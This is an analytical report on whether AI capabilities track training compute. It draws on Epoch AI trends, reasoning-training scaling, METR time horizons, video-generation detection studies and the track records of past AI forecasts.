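Few-step generation, as in the distilled version of LTX 2.3, mainly reduces the compute needed to generate clips, but it could also reduce the compute needed for training. In its last stage of training, ContentV had to generate videos for the judge to score, and a full clip took tens of minutes. So the team cut the clips from 125 frames to 29 and scored only the first frame, which can't teach a model much about motion.

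### Does a late start use up the easy gains?

Video developers inherited the transformer, diffusion, finished image models, and knowledge of how to balance model size against data. This may leave fewer easy gains. Hernandez and Brown argue that methods probably improve fastest before a capability first appears. For example, scaling up a 2013 game-playing method to match AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more. Nobody measures these savings, because nobody trains the less efficient version. By this reasoning, much of video's algorithmic progress happened before Sora and gave video models a strong start.

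The results of Gundlach and colleagues support this. If one switch of design accounts for most of the gains in language models, a modality that begins after the switch can't improve by making it. Video also had its own switch. According to Lin and colleagues, early systems added layers for handling time to image generators, and Sora replaced this design with a single transformer that attends to the whole compressed clip. But Sora was the first famous video system, so this switch is also part of video's starting point.

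Alternatively, a capability that starts late may improve faster because many teams and tools are ready. Lin and colleagues credit Sora with a surge of academic research and industry investment, and they list five open video models that followed it. Their own project, ContentV, depended on two public releases, an image generator from one company and a video compressor from another, so a team in 2021 could not have done the same. This is good evidence that followers gain quickly, but ContentV roughly matched existing open models and didn't overtake the leaders.

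Image generation provides the best evidence that better methods can keep improving a modality, since image generators improved greatly after DALL-E while their known compute grew slowly. Video generators could improve in the same way, but image developers had more room to improve in 2021 because they had not yet adopted much of what video developers started with, including large-scale diffusion models.

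Any measurement of algorithmic progress in video will depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that one current language model design gains 63% a year in efficiency compared with an LSTM but nothing compared with an ordinary transformer. Similarly, the move to diffusion transformers counts as progress in video if the baseline is NÜWA but not if it is Sora, which is already a diffusion transformer.

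## Do language models and reasoning training fit the pattern?

Better methods could soften a slowdown in compute growth, but the hypothesis first depends on growth slowing when a capability reaches the frontier. Too few video developers disclose their compute to show whether this happens in video. Compute records for language models are much better. Growth in their compute slowed to about 5x a year around 2020, when the largest language models caught up with the biggest training runs in AI. It is much less clear that they improved more slowly afterwards.

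### Language models reach the frontier

OpenAI trained GPT-1 in 2018 with about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/5,000 of what the largest game-playing systems had used a year earlier. Two years later, GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which put language models level with the largest training runs of any kind. OpenAI's training compute grew more than 100-fold a year between GPT-1 and GPT-3, but only about 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

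Three models from one company could give a misleading trend, so Epoch AI fitted trends to a much larger set of notable models, dating from June 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, to May 2024. It counts a model as notable if it is highly cited, set a record on a recognised test, has historical importance or has many users. From this set, Epoch took the models that were among the ten largest language models when released, and tested whether a trend that changes speed once fits them better than a steady one. In the best fit, growth slows to 5.0x a year in June 2020.

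The table shows the results of the same test for four groups, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column gives the share of random resamples of the data in which the trend with a break fitted better.

| Group | Growth per year, steady trend | Growth per year after a break | Date of break | Break fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest language models | 10.0x (8.3x–12.0x) | 5.0x (3.1x–7.3x) | Jun 2020 (Apr 2019–Dec 2021) | 98% |
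| All notable language models | 9.5x (7.4x–12.2x) | No clear break | – | 23% |
| Ten largest models of any kind, without AlphaGo | 5.3x (4.9x–5.7x) | 4.2x (3.6x–4.9x) | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016–Aug 2019) | 100% |
| All notable models | 4.1x (3.7x–4.6x) | No clear break | – | 42% |

The comparison uses a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable constants. For the ten largest language models, adding a break improved the score by about 15 points. Statisticians usually treat a gain of more than ten as very strong evidence.

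The size of the slowdown is less certain than its existence. A trend that also allows a sudden jump in 2020 fits about equally well, with later growth of 6.7x a year (interval 3.5x to 9.3x). Epoch says the evidence is consistent with growth of up to 7x. It labels the range of 3.1x to 7.3x a 90% interval in its main text but an 80% interval in its summary.

Notable language models as a whole show no clear break. Smaller developers may still have been catching up after 2020, as the hypothesis would predict, or the break may depend on a handful of very large models, especially GPT-3.

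The claim that language models slowed to the frontier's pace is also somewhat circular, because once the largest language models are the largest models of any kind, the two rates are the same by definition. It is more informative that the frontier did not speed up when the faster-growing language models reached it. If developers had been able to keep multiplying language models' compute by ten or more each year, the frontier would have started growing at that rate too.

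Growth has stayed at the slower pace. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and that of the five largest has grown about 10,000-fold. At 9.5x a year, it would have grown about 400,000-fold over the same period. Budgets seem to determine the growth rate. Training costs are rising about 3.5x a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Together, these would increase compute about 5.2x a year.

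The latest part of the trend is the least certain, because Grok 4, from July 2025, was still the largest known run in a summary Epoch AI published in 2026. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives guesses of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP for those of 2028, which would be growth of about 3.9x a year.

### The earlier slowdown of the whole frontier

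Growth in training compute at the frontier had already slowed once, around 2018. For the ten largest models of any kind, Epoch AI estimates that compute grew 6.9x a year between 2010 and June 2020, but 4.2x a year from 2018 to May 2024. The slowdown also appears for the five largest models and for the twenty largest.

The size of the slowdown depends on whether the data include two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. They used most of their compute to simulate games and were far larger than anything else at the time. Including them makes growth before 2018 look faster and lowers growth afterwards to 3.3x a year. Epoch prefers to leave them out.

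Epoch's tentative explanation is a compute overhang. Experiments before 2018 were small relative to the available hardware, so they could grow quickly until they passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. This applies the starting-scale hypothesis to the whole field, with available hardware in place of the frontier.

Language models don't fit this account neatly. The largest passed 10^22 FLOP in 2019, and there was no sign of a slowdown until GPT-3 reached 30 times that level. So 10^22 FLOP was not a fixed barrier. If the overhang explanation is right, the limit depended on which companies were willing to pay for a large cluster, and it rose as more of them became willing.

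### Did language models improve more slowly after 2020?

The slowdown in compute should have noticeably slowed improvement in quality. Epoch AI estimates that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 came from greater scale. Compute for the ten largest models grew by an average of 10x a year from 2017 to 2024, so it must have grown faster than that before it slowed to 5x. Even a fall from 10x to 5x would cut compute growth by about 30% on a log scale. If the other sources of improvement continued at the same rate, progress would have slowed by at least a fifth.

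The best index of capability can't be used to test this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the highest score on an index based on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Its analysis begins in December 2021, after the break, because only two models from 2019 and 2020 had been tested enough.

METR, an evaluation organisation, has a measure that goes back further. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reports that the time horizon grew at a constant exponential rate from 2019 to 2025. Combined with Epoch's break, this would mean that language models kept improving at the same pace while their compute growth slowed, which counts against the hypothesis. But the record contains very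 few models from before mid-2020. The paper also treats compute as growing at a constant rate over the whole period, so it does not include Epoch's break.

Evidence from later years is better, and it points in the opposite direction from compute. The top score on Epoch's index rose by about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 (90% interval 6 to 11) and 15.5 points a year afterwards (13 to 18). METR's time horizon also began growing about 40% faster in October 2024. The index result rests on 17 record-setting models, and Epoch did not check whether a smooth acceleration fits as well as a sudden one. Still, a trend with a break fit better than a straight line in 80% to 90% of resamples, depending on the measure of fit.

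Over roughly the same period, the training compute of the best models grew slowly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.6x a year. The compute of the largest models kept growing at about 5x a year, but these were often not the best models. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

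The best language models improved unusually fast during the period when their compute grew most slowly. This contradicts the hypothesis if experience is measured by total training compute. The usual explanation is that developers had found a new use for compute, which started at a very small scale.

### Reasoning training starts small

Most of a language model's training compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a huge body of text. Reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning, comes afterwards. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions or programming tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, made reasoning training well known.

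Until then, developers typically used about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on everything after it. Few have disclosed how much they use for reasoning training, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* collects some estimates from 2025:

| Model | Reasoning training (FLOP) | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10^23 | About 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10^23 | Under 1% |
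| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10^20 | Under 0.01% |

DeepSeek-R1 is the best guide to starting scale because it scored about as well as o1, while the other two were trained partly on examples written by earlier reasoning models. Its reasoning training used about 1/80 as much compute as the largest run at the end of 2024. That gap is close to the one in the worked example of catch-up, where the small starter began 100-fold below the frontier.

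The growth that followed was much faster than in that example. OpenAI said it used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier, and it almost certainly meant reasoning training alone. That rate is equivalent to 1,000-fold growth a year. With the frontier growing 5x a year, an 80-fold gap would close in about ten months. Epoch therefore forecast that reasoning training would reach the scale of the largest runs by 2026, and that its growth would then slow to about 4x a year.

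### What each tenfold increase bought

OpenAI published a chart of o1's scores on AIME, a difficult American maths competition, against the compute used for reasoning training. The scores rise in a fairly straight line when compute is on a log scale, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points.

The philosopher Toby Ord compared this line with a second one in the same announcement, which shows how scores rise when a finished model uses more compute per question. The developer pays for this inference compute every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises Ord's argument: a hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reasoning training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reasoning training therefore raised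 the score about half as much, and matching the full gain from inference would take a 10,000-fold increase. Ord adds that much of the benefit of reasoning training comes from teaching models to make good use of longer answers, which cost more to produce.

Epoch agrees with this last point but disputes the size of the gap. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, and Ord's slopes come from only a few points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as the widely used GRPO. OpenAI had little reason to make reasoning training efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget. Epoch also expects the inference costs to fall, because the price of a given level of capability keeps falling.

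Published experiments at smaller scale partly support the straight line. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve, in which scores rise steadily and then level off at a ceiling. In a run of 100,000 chip-hours, the curve fitted to the early part closely predicted the rest. The ceiling differed between methods, and some methods that did better with little compute did worse with a lot. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that such predictions were more accurate for some subjects and training problems than for others.

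Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested how pretraining affects these returns. They pretrained small models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of the two. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt by a roughly constant amount, which was larger for models pretrained on more games. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

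This matters for the version of the hypothesis in which each doubling brings less after a large start. The models that inherited more experience gained more from each tenfold increase, except on easy puzzles, where strong models were running out of room to improve. But Shen and colleagues used at most about 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning per run, and nobody has repeated the experiment near the frontier.

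Cheng and colleagues give a reason to expect a limit to the gains from reasoning training. They compared a model's solutions to maths problems before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. It was usually more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If reasoning training mostly makes a model choose its existing good strategies more often, the gains must end when it always chooses them. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 attempts by the original model. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate both for one attempt and for 1,024 attempts.

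### Has reasoning training slowed down?

The growth in reasoning compute had to slow as it became a larger share of the training budget. When it was 1% of the budget, a tenfold increase raised the total by 9%, but once it equals pretraining compute, a tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as large. If reasoning compute grows 5x a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months instead of four. If each tenfold increase still adds the same number of points, the yearly gain from reasoning compute falls by about three-quarters.

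Developers could put off the slowdown by moving compute from pretraining to reasoning training, but probably not for long. In the law that Shen and colleagues fitted, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget, but only from about 20% to 28% over the range they studied. A developer who stays near that share can increase reasoning compute only slightly faster than total compute.

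Nobody has published a series that would show whether growth in reasoning training slowed. The closest thing to a measurement at the frontier is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which ranges from a tenth of the model's pretraining compute to an equal amount. Even the low end is about 60 times what DeepSeek used for R1 six months earlier. At the high end, xAI was using as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining by July 2025, sooner than forecast.

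Capability gains have not visibly slowed. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the top score on its index had risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If most developers reached the frontier only in 2026, a slowdown would show up in less than a year of that record. Better methods and heavier use of inference could also be hiding a slowdown.

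The leading companies may have one more period of catch-up growth, because they use only part of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of it in 2025. It finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5x. At these rates, companies that start with a quarter of the total and grow 4x a year would use all of it within three years. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects the companies' growth to depend much more on total chip production once their share is large.

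*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how much such a slowdown would delay AI progress. It assumes that spending on compute also drives better methods, and derives that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, models would reach a time horizon of one month at 80% reliability seven years later than the current trend implies. The calculation assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute.

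## How well have the same rules predicted AI progress?

The forecast of a seven-year delay comes from a rule much like Wright's, with compute in place of production. Forecasters can also extend AI trends by date, as the generalised Moore's law does, or rely on their own judgement. Extending past trends forward from GPT-3 would have predicted the size of the largest training runs three and a half years later to within a factor of about five. Model capabilities have been harder to predict. Since 2024 they have improved faster than either rule implied, while some forecasts based on judgement have been too high and others too low.

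### The size of the largest training runs

Epoch AI tested the calendar rule by starting from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in late May 2020 and trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch then calculated how large the rule predicted the record training run would be when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and when Google's Gemini Ultra came out in December 2023. It estimates that training those two models took 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, respectively.

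The first two rows of the table come from Epoch. The next two use growth rates Epoch found in data from before June 2020, which were 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the ten largest. The last row is a baseline that assumes nobody ever beats GPT-3.

| Growth per year | Forecast for GPT-4 (FLOP) | Error | Forecast for Gemini Ultra (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1 × 10^25 | 2x too low | 4 × 10^25 | 1.3x too low |
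| 5x | 3 × 10^25 | 1.5x too high | 8 × 10^25 | 1.6x too high |
| 3.2x | 8 × 10^24 | 2.6x too low | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.7x too low |
| 6.9x | 7 × 10^25 | 3.3x too high | 2.7 × 10^26 | 5.5x too high |
| None | 3 × 10^23 | 67x too low | 3 × 10^23 | 170x too low |

The 4x and 5x rows are not true hindcasts, because Epoch fitted those rates to models released up to May 2024, including both targets. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had only the older rates, which give forecasts for Gemini Ultra that differ by a factor of 15. Still, the forecasts in every row are much more accurate than the baseline.

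The 4x row is closer to a real forecast than it looks, because Epoch published that rate in 2022, the year before GPT-4 came out, using data on notable models since 2010. But the same analysis found slower growth among large-scale models since 2016, so a forecaster who relied on it would have had to choose between two rates.

The forecast also depends on which model it starts from. GPT-3 used about nine times as much training compute as T5, the largest language model of late 2019. A forecaster who started from T5 and assumed 5x growth a year would have predicted about 8 × 10^24 FLOP for GPT-4, which is 2.5 times too low.

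This test covers only compute. A Wright-like forecast of capability requires a forecast of compute, so these errors affect it too, though they become smaller. With an exponent of 0.32, a 5.5-fold error in compute becomes about a 1.7-fold error in cost.

### Tying task length to compute

The best-developed compute rule for AI capability predicts METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long each task takes them. METR then fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

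In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker begin with two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for the gains from better methods:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Here E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra research they get from extra experiments, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If E grows steadily, A settles into steady growth too, at λ/β times the rate of E. Suppose also that developers split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, and that F is a power law with exponent γ. Then, with growth measured on a log scale,

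growth of Y = γ (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

This is Wright's law with the time horizon in place of cost. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, and a horizon that used to double every seven months would double every 14 months.

The rule has the weakness that Sahal identified in experience curves. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon grew by about 3.3x a year and compute by 3x to 4x, and these trends would look the same if the time horizon depended on time and not on compute. The paper's claim that compute causes the growth comes from its assumptions.

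The paper therefore tested models that differed in compute but not in date. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families each contain models of several sizes built with nearly the same methods. On log scales, the time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line across about four orders of magnitude. After allowing for differences in level between families and between benchmarks, one shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. That rose to 95% after a correction for the larger Llama models having trained on the same text as the smaller ones.

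Whitfill and co-authors do not treat this as decisive, because there are only two families and the line flattens slightly at the top. They also inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores. The test concerns only the first equation, so it gives no evidence on whether extra experimental compute produces better methods at the assumed rate. That assumption is why a compute slowdown slows progress so much in the model.

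The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterward. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay at 80% reliability is longer because models would reach that milestone later, so more of the growth they need falls in the slow period.

This rule and the calendar rule make almost the same forecast until 2028, so data from 2026 can't test the predicted delay. That data can only show whether the time horizon still grows in step with compute.

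### Did capabilities keep pace with compute?

When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it found that the time horizons of recent models were growing much faster than the original trend of one doubling every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, or 10x a year, without any matching rise in compute growth. After two years at that pace, the time horizon is about nine times as long as the old trend implies. The proportional rule would have predicted this only if compute had also grown by roughly 10x a year.

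The post favors the catch-up growth of reasoning training as the explanation, so it predicted that progress would return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reasoning training took a sizeable share of the budget. This is one of the few dated forecasts that follow from the starting-scale hypothesis. So far, evidence from late 2026 doesn't support it.

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how hard it is to score such predictions. On 14 January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In March,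 Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative.

A seven-month doubling time would have predicted a time horizon of about 6.4 hours for Opus 4.6, but the estimate was 12 hours, 1.9 times as long. The 95% interval around that estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes 6.4. METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Some commenters on the forum post pointed out that the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at 80% reliability lies close to a straight line through earlier models.

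Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon may never be scored cleanly. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

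METR has since found faster progress on a different measure. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A calendar rule fitted to the earlier period would have predicted only about half of the following year's gain. Progress was already fast in that earlier period, because Epoch's own index sped up around April 2024.

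Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI systems, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when the data include other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

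The proportional rule can't produce an acceleration like this, because it treats experimental compute as the only input to better methods. The paper's appendix adds research labour as a second input. Suppose, for example, that compute grows 3.5x a year, that compute and labour matter equally for improving methods, that λ/β is 1, and that research labour was roughly constant before. To double the time horizon's growth rate while compute keeps growing at the same rate, effective labour would have to grow about 43-fold a year. Hiring could not achieve that, but running many more copies of capable AI systems might. METR's finding is therefore much stronger evidence against the assumption that only compute drives research than against the idea that compute matters.

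It also adds to the evidence that language models did not improve more slowly after they reached the frontier.

Evidence for the speed-up is mixed on other measures. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with other models on four metrics. On three, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast, though several other curves also fitted individual metrics well. The fourth, an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

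Test scores may also exaggerate what models can do at work, so a rule that predicts scores well may still predict practical usefulness badly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted scores on Epoch's index into time horizons and compared them with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from internal use. At 80% reliability, the converted figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Both sets of numbers could be right, because internal work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear success criteria.

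### What people forecast

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022, is the largest of these tests of human judgement. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts. They exchanged arguments in stages and submitted their final forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

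Superforecasters and experts predicted how much the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 would cost, counting only compute. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared these with Epoch's estimate of $60 million for 2023. The predictions were for the largest experiment to date, so the 2024 figure can't be lower than the 2023 one. If Epoch is right, the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of at least 1.7, and the experts' median was either right or too low.

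The forecasters had good reasons for caution. Teams noted that the cost of the largest runs seemed stuck at about $10 million, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that developers were running short of text to train on. One team had considered an older trend under which the largest run should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion by 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. A rule that extended that trend would have done far worse than the superforecasters, who seem to have overcorrected after seeing it fail.

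They also expected slow growth afterwards. Their 5th and 95th percentile forecasts imply that spending on the largest run would grow by 6% to 11% a year between 2024 and 2050, and the experts' forecasts imply 6% to 20%. Epoch's range was 34% to 91%, and it more recently estimated that training costs are rising about 3.5x a year. These long-run forecasts could still come true if spending levels off, since the growth rates are averages over 26 years.

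Tournament participants also forecast how much less compute better methods would need to match AlexNet on ImageNet. The superforecasters' range works out to an improvement of 1.2x to 1.6x a year, and the experts' to 1.4x to 1.7x. The rate up to 2019 was 1.7x, so almost everyone expected a slowdown. Participants argued that a 44-fold gain in seven years would be hard to sustain, and that nobody had submitted new entries to OpenAI's efficiency leaderboard. Some extended the trend, which gave a 382-fold gain by 2024 and nearly 10,000-fold by 2030.

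Their forecasts of the inputs also did not fit their forecasts of the result. An Epoch model uses spending, hardware and better methods to estimate the date of transformative AI, defined as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance by 2070, but when the institute asked the superforecasters directly, they said 3.75%. The experts' figures were 65% and 16%. Either the participants distrusted this kind of model or they did not connect the two questions. Anyone using human judgement to forecast video progress should therefore ask about compute and quality separately.

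### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts by people who follow AI for a living have also erred in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, which the project considers a worse indicator. By November 2026, though, METR's estimate of the speed-up was several months ahead of the scenario, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

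Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made errors of the same two kinds. Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) of having seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt calculated that the doubling time had shortened from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR later enlarged its set of tasks, which brought the 2025 figure nearer to 90 days, so the measurements used to grade a forecast can change. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x.

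| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Target | Forecast | Simple trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Oct 2022 | Cost of largest run by end of 2024 | $35 million | Over $200 million | At least $60 million |
| Tournament experts | Oct 2022 | Cost of largest run by end of 2024 | $60 million | Over $200 million | At least $60 million |
| *AI 2027* | Apr 2025 | Pace of progress in 2025 | 100% | – | 58–66% |
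| Cotra | Jan 2026 | Time horizon at end of 2026 | 24 hours | Just under 20 hours | About 12 hours by February |
| Greenblatt | For 2026 | Speed-up from AI | 1.15–1.3x | 1x | About 1.9x at Anthropic |

Forecasts based on compute could be correct even if the reasoning behind them was wrong. In early 2025 Epoch AI argued that progress had felt slow since GPT-4 because compute had barely grown. If better methods double efficiency every five months, a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 17 months of progress in methods. Together with the ten months of progress in methods left in the year, that would make more than two years' worth of progress by the end of 2025. The article expected typical new models to use around 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 15 times GPT-4's compute.

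Progress did speed up, but most of the leading models used far less compute than that. The article also predicted that models would keep struggling with long, coherent work. But METR recorded its fastest gains on software tasks of increasing length, the closest measure of that ability.

Long-range forecasts based on compute have a better reputation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reviews attempts to predict when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when computers would match the brain. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted 2010, which he changed to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050, and a later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040. Davidson's model now gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and methods both improved faster than originally assumed.

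The review considers this a surprisingly good record, which is generous for predictions that span 40 years. Within months, its own group had to revise its median forecast for full automation of coding by three to five years, mostly because it changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research and less because of new evidence. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the data in forecasts this complex.

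### Forecasting video from images

The most direct test of the starting-scale hypothesis would fit each rule to image generation, start it from video's first measured quality, and compare its forecast with video's actual progress. The detection studies allow a rough version of this test. For images, the detection rate fell from 71% to 54% in about three years, or from 21 points above chance to four. If that gap shrank by a constant fraction each year, it shrank by 42% a year.

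Under the calendar rule, video's excess should also fall by 42% a year. The compute rule requires an estimate of how fast compute for image generators grew. Data from public models suggest at most 1.3x a year, and undisclosed models could raise that to 3.4x. Dividing the rate of improvement by the growth rate gives an exponent of about 2.1 for 1.3x growth and 0.45 for 3.4x. Growth in video compute is equally uncertain, so the table covers rates from no growth to 5x a year, the frontier's pace.

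| Starting point for video | Target date | Calendar rule | Compute rule | No change | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% in Feb 2024 (assumed for the first Sora) | Mid-2025 | 62% | 50–75% | 75% | 62% |
| 75% in Dec 2024 (*FakeParts*, including Veo 2) | Mid-2025 | 69% | 55–75% | 75% | 62% |
| 62% in mid-2025 | Jan 2026 | 59% | 52–62% | 62% | 66% |

The hypothesis predicts that viewers will detect AI-generated video more often than the calendar rule forecasts. This happened only in the last row, where assuming no change would have been more accurate than both rules. The calendar rule was exactly right in the first row, and in the second row, video improved faster than images had. Each error is about seven points, which is smaller than the 12-point difference between studies of the closely related Veo 3 and Veo 3.1. The first row depends on a guess about Sora's detection rate, and the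 second depends on the mixed clips in *FakeParts*.

The compute rule fails in a more basic way, because its forecasts span up to 25 points and almost any result would fit them. The exponent of 2.1 also looks implausible as a return on compute. It would mean that each doubling of compute removed 77% of the remaining excess, which is close to the 83% learning rate for milk. As with milk, the more likely explanation is that something else improved images while compute grew slowly.

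Three kinds of data would turn this into a proper test:

- The training compute of the image generators behind the 71% and 54% figures, and of the video generators that viewers judged.
- Detection rates for early video systems such as Gen-2, which would replace the assumed starting point.
- Detection rates from a single group of viewers for old and new output of both kinds.

Even then, it would take time to tell the rules apart. From 62% in mid-2025, the calendar rule forecasts 54% for video by mid-2027, while the compute rule with the lower exponent would forecast 59% if video's compute grew by only 1.4x a year. If AI systems speed up research on video as METR believes they have sped up work on Anthropic's models, video could improve faster than both forecasts, because image generators made most of their recorded progress before such help was available.
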